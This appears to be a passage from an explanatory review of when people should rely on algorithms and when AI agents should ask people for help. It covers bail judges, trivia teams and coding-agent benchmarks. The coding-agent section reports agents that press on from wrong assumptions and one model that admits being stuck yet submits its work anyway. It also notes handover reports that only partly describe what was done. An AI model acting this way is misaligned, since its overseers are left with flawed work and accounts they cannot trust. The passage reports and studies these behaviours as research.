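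Another option is to limit the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out when someone should use them. They should override only if the gain is at least as large as the expected value of keeping the override for later. Suppose a caseworker has one override and two decisions left. For each decision, an override has a 50% chance of gaining nothing, a 25% chance of gaining 2 and a 25% chance of gaining 10. Saving the override for the last decision is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3 on average, so the caseworker should pass up a gain of 2 now but take a gain of 10.

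A limit like this might make people keep their overrides for real broken legs. But in the model, caseworkers can see how much an override would gain, and most of the bail judges apparently could not. For them, a limit would reduce the number of bad overrides without making the remaining ones better. Real caseworkers may not ration their overrides carefully either. In data from homelessness services in St. Louis, overrides were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and the timing of new cases could also explain that.

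### Other aims, and who answers for the decision

Bail is unusual in having one lawful aim. The St. Louis caseworkers who allocate scarce transitional housing may have two. Official policy puts the most vulnerable households first, but managers may judge the service by how many households stay housed, which favours those who would benefit most. A caseworker who overrides the standard rule may be pursuing the second aim, in which case it would be wrong to count the override as a prediction error. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, argues that discretion also involves an institution's values. Staff can resent strict orders to follow an algorithm, and people whom it labels "high-risk" may strongly prefer a human decision.

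Letting only some judges override the algorithm could also seem unfair to defendants, since only some would have a judge who could consider special circumstances. But a defendant's chance of release already depends on which judge hears the case. The judges in the bail study released anywhere from just over 70% to more than 95% of defendants, and holding most judges to one rule would reduce that variation.

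The law is a harder obstacle, because many rules assume that the decision is made by a person who can overrule the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The same work argues that overseers need to know they may override the system, and that doing so must not harm their careers. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act gives people extra safeguards against decisions made without meaningful human involvement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that an organisation might avoid these safeguards by having a person look at each prediction, even if that person almost always approves it. By the same reasoning, an official who must always follow the algorithm adds no meaningful involvement, so withdrawing discretion from less skilled officials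 could make their decisions legally automated.

Keeping a person formally responsible doesn't ensure that they use their own judgement. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that following the recommendation may have made judges feel safer from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. If so, some judges follow the algorithm because doing so protects them, whether or not they agree with it.

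Public pressure can have the same effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so greater accountability led the judges to follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving the outcome. In the button-prediction studies, students who felt more responsible also accepted the aid's answer more often, but there it was usually the better answer.

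A court that wants to keep every judge legally responsible could still require any judge who overrides the score to name the fact that the algorithm lacks. This would discourage overrides based on a vague impression, and over time the court could check which of those facts predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the private information that skilled judges use. That would improve the recommendations for every judge but leave skilled judges with less reason to override them.

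## Language models that decide when to ask a person

A bail judge sees the algorithm's recommendation before each decision and can reject it, but someone who gives a task to a language model may see nothing until the model has finished. Language models write text and computer code, and many now work as agents that carry out long tasks in many steps, running commands and editing files. At any step the model can go ahead, decline to answer, ask a question or hand the task back. The person can accept the result, check it or take over, but they can step in only when the model stops or when they happen to be watching. The model therefore makes much of the decision about when to rely on it.

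In one task from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a model has to count the "quick pit stops" in a database, but the instructions don't define "quick". The model can choose a limit itself and return a number that looks right, or it can ask. The limit is private information, so a more capable model couldn't work it out either. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) separates this uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. A user can easily say what they want, but if the model is unsure how to fix a fault that the user doesn't understand either, asking will probably only waste time.

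### What a question is worth

A model shouldn't ask about everything, because questions take up people's time, as they do with driverless taxis. Let *p* be the model's chance of being right without asking, *a* its chance after asking, *E* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of interrupting the person. The model should ask when

(*a* − *p*) × *E* > *c*

This resembles the deferral rule for scans, but it also counts the person's time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right on 80% of tasks without asking and 95% after asking, that an error takes an hour to repair, and that a question takes five minutes. Asking saves an average of 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes of repairs, more than the five minutes the question takes. But if the model estimates its unaided accuracy at 92%, asking appears to save less than two minutes, so it will guess. Over 100 tasks, guessing every time would lead to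 1,200 minutes of repairs, compared with 800 minutes of questions and repairs if the model always asked.

The model could do better still if it could identify which tasks need a question. Suppose all 20 errors come from 25 tasks with a missing detail. Asking about only those 25 would take 125 minutes and repairs would take 300, for a total of 425 minutes. A model that is 80% sure of every task can't save this time, even though it is perfectly calibrated on average.

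### Trivia teams with two AI partners

When people can see the models' answers, they can be very good at choosing between them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players, who formed nine teams and played 24 games. Each team picked two AI partners from a pool of 16 that entrants in an open competition had built from models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since outperformed those models.

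The games tested two kinds of reliance. In the first part, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. A team could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so leaving it unmuted meant delegating to it without seeing its answers first. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

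Teams muted their AIs between 30% and 100% of the time, depending on the theme of the round. Muting earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving their AIs active would have, and these teams captured 79% of the gain possible for someone who knew every answer in advance. This estimate is rough, because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had been muted. But only 9% of the decisions to mute came at the best moment, and 73% came too late.

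In the second part, each team agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI's answers were right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time. A perfect chooser among the three answers would have scored 81.2%. The teams did slightly better because they sometimes worked out an answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first. The students in the button-prediction experiment fell about 20 points short of a perfect chooser.

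Teams had no answer or little confidence in about half of the cases, and they then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. Under-reliance was rare overall, but it varied greatly with the situation:

| Team wrong at first, right answer available from an AI | Cases | Team failed to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 998 | 3.9% |
| The two AIs agreed | 417 | 0.7% |
| The two AIs disagreed | 581 | 6.2% |
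| One AI agreed with the team's wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% |
| Team unsure of its first answer | 820 | 1.1% |
| Team confident in its first answer | 178 | 16.9% |

The 3.9% is low largely because most of these teams had no firm view to give up. When they were confident and wrong, they missed the right answer about one time in six. About half of all the failures came from the 31 cases where one AI backed the team's mistake. With so few cases, the 64.5% failure rate is imprecise, but it suggests that a second AI can do harm by making a wrong answer look confirmed. Over-reliance was rarer, at 1.7%. It never occurred when the AIs agreed and occurred 4.5% of the time when they disagreed.

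One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what teams relied on when they changed their answers. The next table covers the 682 changes where the team had a real choice and at least one available answer was right.

| What the team went by | Cases | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs gave the same answer | 375 | 100% |
| The team's own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
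| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| An AI's stated confidence | 11 | 54.5% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50.0% |

The table leaves out cases where everyone was wrong, so the 100% doesn't mean that two AIs in agreement were always right. The more important result may be that the players' own knowledge often let them recognise an answer they hadn't been able to produce, which gave them the kind of cue the button-prediction students lacked. The question writers also tried to write questions that would bring out different strengths in people and AIs, so a perfect chooser had more to gain here than it might in ordinary work.

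### When the person is better placed than the model

The trivia players decided when to use the AIs. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) instead tested whether a model involves a person when the person has the advantage. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the pair won when either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn, and the model decided whether to move its own or give the move to the person, with or without recommending a direction.

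The researchers first had each model solve 50 mazes alone. They then varied who started closer to the target, with either one figure five moves away and the other seven, or both five moves away. The last three columns show how often the model gave the first move to the person.

| | Mazes solved alone | Model closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
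| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models involved the person mostly when it helped. Command R involved the person more often, in 42.5% of first moves compared with 27.5% for GPT 5.6 Sol, but its choices had little to do with whether it or the person was closer. Judged only by how often it asked for help, Command R would have looked like the better partner.

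The model that most needed help was therefore the worst at deciding when to get it, but one weak model isn't enough to establish a rule. Each percentage also comes from 40 games that provide less evidence than 40 different games would, because four of the researchers played the human part using the same ten mazes. The first decision came before the person had done anything, so each percentage reflects only ten different starting positions.

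The person's advantage was also unusually easy to detect. The model saw the whole maze and could count the moves, while the person saw only the area around their own figure. The experiment shows that capable models can compare two distances, which is much easier than judging whether a person has information the model lacks. Whenever a model gave its partner the first move, it also recommended a direction. That made sense because only the model had the complete map, but it would make less sense where the person had better information. The models' instructions described the partner as a teammate and never as a human.

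### Coding agents that guess or carry on

Trinh and colleagues tested the harder judgement in April 2026. They took 300 database and software tasks that leading models could mostly do, and removed or obscured three to five details in each. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work, and it could ask for help at any time. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the person. It supplied a missing detail if the agent asked for it, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

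Each cell gives the figure for database tasks first and software tasks second. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| | Passed with all details | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
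| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |

The pass rates understate how well the agents asked, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to Claude's 39% pass rate on the database tasks. Even so, the GPT models left about three quarters or more of the gaps unresolved, and many of the questions agents asked were useless. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without help, so the results don't measure how often agents need to ask in ordinary work.

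The models failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly carried on from a wrong assumption and rarely asked, while Claude more often acknowledged the difficulty in its written reasoning. In 45% of one group of its failures, Claude wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, so better detection of gaps would not have been enough in those cases. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had already found that models struggled to tell vague instructions from clear ones, although interacting with the user improved their results by up to 74%.

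A question can also come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested four models in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* and found that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10% of the way through a task. Clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After that, agents did worse with any clarification than if they had never asked, perhaps because they had to redo work with little time left. This makes it harder to rely on people to notice a misunderstanding, since there may be little sign of one in the first tenth of a task.

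An agent's last resort is to hand a task back. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in October with eight models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5. They asked agents to repair software faults and added obstacles, some of which only outside help could remove, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. Agents had at most 80 steps and, on average, had seen enough to establish what was wrong after seven or eight.

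When an obstacle required outside help, 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence to show that it did, yet about a third continued until they ran out of steps. The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a person and told them that not finishing was acceptable. The share that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Such a large drop from a simple tool suggests that many agents had continued because their set-up gave them no good way to stop. The tool also caused a few agents to give up on tasks they could have finished.

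The tool barely helped Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. For that model, Chen and colleagues added a separate program that checked for the same evidence and prompted a review of the remaining work. The share of tasks completed after the obstacle was gone rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. An agent can therefore depend on something outside itself to make the reliance decision. But 35.7% of agents' handover reports only partly described their progress and testing, so the next person would have had to find out what the agent had already done.

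### Who stops the work in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in real use with how often people interrupted it. Anthropic examined half a million human interruptions and half a million completed turns. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

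Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify vague requests (13%), request passwords or access (12%) and get approval (11%). Only the offers of a choice and the requests for approval clearly return a decision to the person. In most of the other cases, Claude lacked information or access that it needed.

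People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In many of the first group, Claude probably should have asked a question but didn't. A high rate of questions therefore doesn't show that Claude asks them at the right time, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons, and product features may affect how often Claude stops.

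More experienced users gave Claude more freedom but also interrupted it more often. New users let it act without their approval for each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble.

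Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. This is mixed reliance, though nobody designed it that way. As in the arrangement where shop buyers decide about new products and an algorithm handles the rest, people keep the decisions that depend most on what they know and want.

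### Whether a model's confidence shows when it is wrong

A model can make good reliance decisions alone only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. This was the case in the photograph experiment but not in Xu and colleagues' 2026 test of GPT-5-mini. In the trivia games, choosing by stated confidence was little better than chance when the team and the AIs disagreed.

Gor and colleagues found that confidence scores were more useful for comparing one AI's answers with each other than for comparing answers from two AIs. When two AIs were asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Each AI's scores might help a person tell its better answers from its worse ones, but a person who chose the answer with the higher score would have been wrong. The same problem arises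 when a company replaces one model with another and keeps the old confidence threshold for asking a person.

Models that ask more questions on difficult tasks may be able to detect their own uncertainty to some extent. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports this pattern in a system of several cooperating coding agents and describes the system's uncertainty as well calibrated. But the pattern, which also appears in Claude Code, is weak evidence of that ability, because complex tasks usually take more steps and even a model that asked at random would ask more questions during them. A better test is whether the model would have been wrong where it asked and was right where it didn't.

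A separate model can also make the estimate. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, had a small model read an agent's proposed step and estimate the risk that it would fail. Blocking risky steps reduced execution errors by 6 to 8 percentage points and running costs by 14% to 19% when the agents were Qwen3-Coder-480B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A system could use the same estimate to decide when to call a person, but a step can run without errors and still do something the user didn't want.

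Training can improve the decision to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Leaving aside the final reward, asking a question raises the model's expected reward when the chance of targeting a gap is above one in four, because 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 × 0.1. Raising the penalty to 0.3 would move this threshold to one in two. The sizes of the reward and penalty therefore determine how much of a person's time the model will take up with questions that may not target a gap.

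After training on 120 tasks, the model found more of the gaps in new tasks, asked fewer useless questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks helped with software tasks and vice versa, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of common gaps. But every task in the benchmark contained at least three gaps, so the result doesn't show that the trained model would avoid asking questions when the instructions were complete. The improvement in its questions also isn't direct evidence that its stated confidence had become more accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes a different reward, for questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, so that a model gains nothing from a question that only sounds helpful.

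### Whether people check any better

People also misjudge when to check, so a poorly calibrated model doesn't automatically make the person the better decider. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (February 2026), 240 people repeatedly estimated an AI's accuracy as they saw its right and wrong answers. They revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half (0.52) as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

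Suppose someone believes that an AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get six of ten answers right. The AI then gets nine of the next ten right. Under Bayes' rule, their estimate should rise to 15 out of 20, or 75%. Someone who moved only 0.52 of the way to 75% would reach about 68%. The experiment's standard wasn't unreasonably strict, because the researchers inferred how firmly each participant held their view from the participant's own prediction of how one right or wrong answer would change it.

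Participants also carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next. Those who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of its accuracy started the next about 3 points higher, even though its accuracy differed by task, at 30% on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers, so the experiment tested people's beliefs and not a real model. But people use one chatbot for many kinds of work, and someone impressed by its writing could easily check its travel plans too little.

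The trivia players also tended to prefer explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, which were weak signs of a right answer. They gave little weight to whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question, which was a better sign. But teams learned to choose better when the AIs disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% of the time by the end.

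They saw all the answers and heard the correct one soon afterwards. People using an agent often have neither advantage, and checking gets harder as the work grows. Anthropic estimated from its February data on the wider use of its models that people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

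How well people can supervise an agent also depends on how well they understand the task. In the coding sessions that Anthropic examined, people the classifier rated as novices at the task achieved verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. The comparison accounted for the type and value of the work, but the more knowledgeable users may have differed in other ways. Novices are less likely to notice when an agent has made a wrong assumption, so it matters more that the agent asks them, though they may also be less able to answer.

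## Which conditions favour the person, the aid or a mixture

Trivia teams were very good at choosing between their own answers and an AI's, while coding agents often failed to ask when they should have. Results in the other cases are just as mixed.

| Case | Who made the reliance decision | Compared with | What did best | Tested against always following the better party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button prediction | The aid, using a tally or metareliance | Students choosing for themselves | The tally and metareliance, about level | No; by calculation, about level with the tally |
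| Drone footage | The operator, with the aid taking over at times | The operator, with or without arrows | No clear winner | No; by calculation, about level with all three |
| Aborted take-offs | The pilot at low speed, the computer near V1 | Always the pilot or always the computer | Switching with speed | Yes, but only in a mathematical model |
| Photographs | The AI, deferring when its score was low | People who could delegate, and each party alone | The AI deferring to people | Yes; deferral won by 10 points |
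| Medical scans | An algorithm | Doctors alone and AI alone | The algorithm, in most simulations | Yes, on past scans |
| Bail and car parts | Judges and buyers, by overriding | The algorithm without overrides | The algorithm overall, buyers for new parts | Yes; overrides lost on average |
| Language models | Trivia teams; coding agents | First answers and a random AI's; complete instructions | Trivia teams; no winner for agents | Only roughly for trivia, not for agents |

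The tasks differ too much to rank the arrangements from the table. Only the photograph experiment let both people and an AI make the choice on the same cases and also measured how each did alone. The last column matters most, because an arrangement that can't beat this simple policy is hard to justify on accuracy. Deferral beat it for photographs and most of the scans. Trivia teams probably did too, although they were compared with a randomly chosen AI, not the best one.

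### How far apart the two are

A large gap in average accuracy makes it hard to improve on the better party, as in the button task.

Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person and an AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* divides a difference in performance by how much scores typically vary, so if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, this is a loss of 2.3 points. The combination did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

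People made the final decision in over 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at the task are also better at judging when to trust it. But the pattern could arise without any difference in judgement, because people tend to keep their own answers.

Suppose a person keeps 90% of their right answers and gives up 40% of their wrong ones when the AI disagrees. In 100 cases where only one of them is right, the AI is right in 70 and the person in 30. The person keeps 27 right answers and switches to the AI's right answer 28 times, for a total of 55. Always following the AI would have scored 70. If the person is right in 70 cases and the AI in 30, the same habits give 63 + 12 = 75, five more than ignoring the AI. The person is no better at choosing in the second example, but their tendency to keep their own answers does less harm because those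 answers are right more often.

Skill at choosing probably varies too. Vaccaro's group describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. People working alone were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and 81% of the time with bird photographs. With the AI's help they reached 69% on the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, which was better than either alone. If people and the AI erred independently, then when only one of them was right, people chose the right answer about 60% of the time with the reviews and 86% with the birds. No single pair of habits like those in the example could produce both figures.

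These results are strong evidence about how well people decide when to rely on an aid, but they provide very little evidence about how well aids make that decision. Only three of the experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. Their average gain (*g* = 0.22) comes from four measurements and could easily be due to chance.

Combinations also did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when people had to pick from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but seemed to do better when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain is not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two effects is significant. A writer can improve on both their own draft and the AI's by keeping one of the AI's paragraphs and rewriting the rest, but someone choosing between two finished answers can't combine them this way.

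*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated follow-up to the 2024 review, covers much more research on generative AI and reaches a similar result. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second gap looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so this isn't good evidence that combinations have got worse. The first figure comes from 1,955 measurements and the second from only 171. Few studies also tested the AI alone, so most of this research still can't show whether people should have been involved.

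In health care, most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found benefits from teams of people and AI. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a team can beat the doctor alone much more easily than it can beat both the doctor and the AI. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 health-care studies and found that teams beat both less often than expected, according to a summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Clinicians in those studies also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the decision to the other. The success of deferral with past mammograms may therefore not carry over to all medical work.

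### Signs of who is right in a particular case

To outperform the better of the person and the aid, a mixture needs some sign of which is right in each case. Stated confidence is the obvious candidate, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that good calibration alone does not ensure that it works.

They consider yes-or-no questions where all errors count equally. Each party states a probability, and both are perfectly calibrated. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into one answer, for example by following whoever is more confident. The researchers call a rule reliable if it never scores below the *less* accurate party, whatever the cases are like. This is a very low bar, but they proved that the only rules that clear it always follow the same party, except where another party is completely certain. (What the rule does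 when that party is at exactly 50% makes no difference.)

A small example with nine photographs shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Number of photographs | Soldier in the picture? | Person's answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | "Present", 67% sure | "Absent", 75% sure |
| 1 | No | "Present", 67% sure | "Absent", certain |
| 6 | No | "Absent", certain | "Absent", 75% sure |

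The person and the program are both calibrated. The person is right about two of the three photographs they are 67% sure about, and the program is right about six of the eight to which it assigns 75% confidence. Alone, the person gets eight right and the program gets seven. Following whichever is more confident also gets seven right, because the program is more confident than the person about the two soldiers it misses.

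With nine more photographs in which the roles are reversed, the person and the program each get 15 of the 18 right, but the rule gets only 14. The proof constructs a set of cases like this for any rule that sometimes decides against the person and sometimes against the program.

A record of how the two behave together would solve the problem, because it would show that the soldier is there whenever one party is 67% sure of "present" and the other is 75% sure of "absent". A rule that follows the less confident party, unless one of them is certain, would get all 18 right. Calibration measures how often each party is right at a given level of confidence, but not how often it is right at that level *when the other party disagrees*.

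The theorem shows that any such rule will fail somewhere, but not that it will usually fail. It doesn't apply if the parties' errors are known to be independent, but nobody can guarantee this for a person and an AI, since the same shadow may mislead both. The main remaining option is to learn when to rely on each from past cases in which both answers and the truth are known. CoDoC does this for scans. The deferral rule in the photograph experiment didn't, so its success there doesn't guarantee that a similar rule would work elsewhere. Choosing by confidence did work in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people and an AI checked the facts in AI-written sentences and the combined ratings were more accurate than either's alone.

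The exception for certainty suggests a simple arrangement in which one party decides and the other corrects only obvious mistakes, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. But Peng and colleagues' guarantee requires real certainty, and even 95% isn't enough. People often claim certainty when they are wrong. In the fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 16% of the statements that people called definitely true were false, and 29% of those they called definitely false were true.

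### Sorting cases by the AI's confidence

The fact-checking experiment shows how a designer can use past cases to decide which ones to automate. GPT-4o estimated the chance that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted its estimates until they were well calibrated. Then 1,501 people each saw these estimates for 30 statements, could look things up, and gave their own answers. For every level of the AI's estimate, *x*, this gave the share of statements that people classified correctly, which the researchers call *V*(*x*). The AI alone is right with probability *x* if it answers "true" and 1 − *x* if it answers "false". The rule is therefore to automate a case when

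the larger of *x* and 1 − *x* > *V*(*x*)

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have scored higher by following the AI. When its estimate was 50%, the AI could do no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the resulting arrangements on new participants.

| Arrangement | Right answers |
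|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People who always see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI settles the cases where it is confident, people settle the rest without seeing its estimate | 74.7% |
| The same, but people see its estimate | 74.9% |

The best mixture beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, and 1.4 of those came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. People and the AI were therefore most useful working on different cases, rather than improving each other's answers as is usually hoped.

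Combining the person's and the AI's estimates could also have added little accuracy. The researchers calculated that a program with access to both would have scored 75.3%. If people must make every decision, showing them the AI's estimate is still worthwhile, since it raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Showing the estimate as one of three levels, like a traffic light, worked as well as showing exact percentages.

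Agarwal's group also used the method to predict what would happen if the AI improved. They replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and assumed people would respond to a given estimate the same way as before.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People who always see its estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Gain from the best mixture over the AI alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
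| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

In this calculation, leaving every decision to people scored no worse than full automation with the older model. With the newer model it scores 3.4 points lower, because people would override the AI too often. People would still handle about one statement in seven, but mostly ones where they are hardly better than the AI. Even the 0.4 points may not be entirely real, because when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

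People may still add value in some tasks as AI improves. The participants in this study were laypeople checking statements drawn from Wikipedia, and Sol also had access to most of what they could find out.

### What each party can see

Private information is a good reason to involve a person, but the cases differ on whether the person should also decide when to use it. Buyers made good use of what suppliers told them about new parts, but most bail judges did worse than the algorithm even though they had information it lacked.

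The theoretical paper *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the difference. It splits the effect of showing people an AI's answer into the value of what the answer adds to their knowledge and the harm from using it badly. In the model, people count evidence that they and the AI both have twice, as radiologists did with AI predictions. The best arrangement then depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has.

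- With little overlap, help from even a weak AI is useful.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, so it is better to withhold its answer until the AI is good enough for the new information to outweigh the double counting.
- With high overlap, helping people is never the best choice. The person should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong.

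In all three situations, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people keep making the same mistake when they use it. Training people could delay this by correcting the mistake.

Nalisnick and colleagues show that the person's private information is a problem when the algorithm chooses who should answer. The algorithm can still pass the decision to the person who has that information, and for this it sometimes needs only a sign that the information exists. A retailer's program has no access to what a supplier tells a buyer, but it can detect that a part is new and send the decision to the buyer. Similarly, a hospital could record for its program whether a patient has notes from an earlier operation, even if the program can't read them.

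People who delegate to an AI also see only part of the situation, and that affects which AI they should use. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* gives an example in which the right answer is a number, such as the most a shopper should pay for something. The shopper knows which of four kinds of purchase it is, and the AI has data showing which of four states the market is in. All 16 combinations are equally likely.

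| Right answer | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Purchase D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the square of the error. A shopper who knows only that this is purchase C can answer 40 and be right every time. For the other purchases, the shopper's best answer is the row's average of 12, which gives an average loss of 272.

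An AI built to do well alone answers with each column's average (14, 12, 40 or 10). Its average loss over the whole table is 202. The shopper keeps purchase C and delegates the rest, and the pair's average loss is 54.5.

The designer could instead ignore purchase C, since the shopper will never delegate it. The AI would then answer with the average of the other three rows, about 5.3, 2.7, 40 or 0. Its average loss when working alone would rise to 268, because it would be far off on purchase C, but the pair's loss would fall to 5.3, about a tenth of what it was.

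Designers could watch which cases people delegate, rebuild the AI for those cases, and repeat. The paper shows that this process can settle on an AI that isn't the best possible, and that finding the best one is computationally hard in general. In simulations, though, the process often does quite well. The model also assumes that people know whether they or the AI are better at each kind of case. If a shopper delegated purchase C by mistake, the specialised AI would do much more damage than the ordinary one. A specialised AI suits people who judge well when to delegate, and many participants in the photograph experiment did not.

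### Feedback, and whether there is anything to learn

If people are poor at deciding when to rely on an aid, quick feedback might help them improve, but experiments so far have given them little chance to do so. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

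Results tended to be better with feedback (*g* = 0.12 against the better party) than without it (*g* = −0.17), but the difference was uncertain. It was clearer in studies that also explained the AI's answers, where there was a likely gain with feedback (*g* = 0.30) and a clear loss without it (*g* = −0.31). These opposite results may be why explanations made no difference on average in the original meta-analysis. A plausible reason for the pattern is that an explanation makes any answer more convincing, and people need to see how the answers turn out before they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

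None of the studies varied only the feedback, so these differences could have other causes. In the table, trivia teams chose better as they gained experience, but feedback didn't improve delegation in the photograph experiments.

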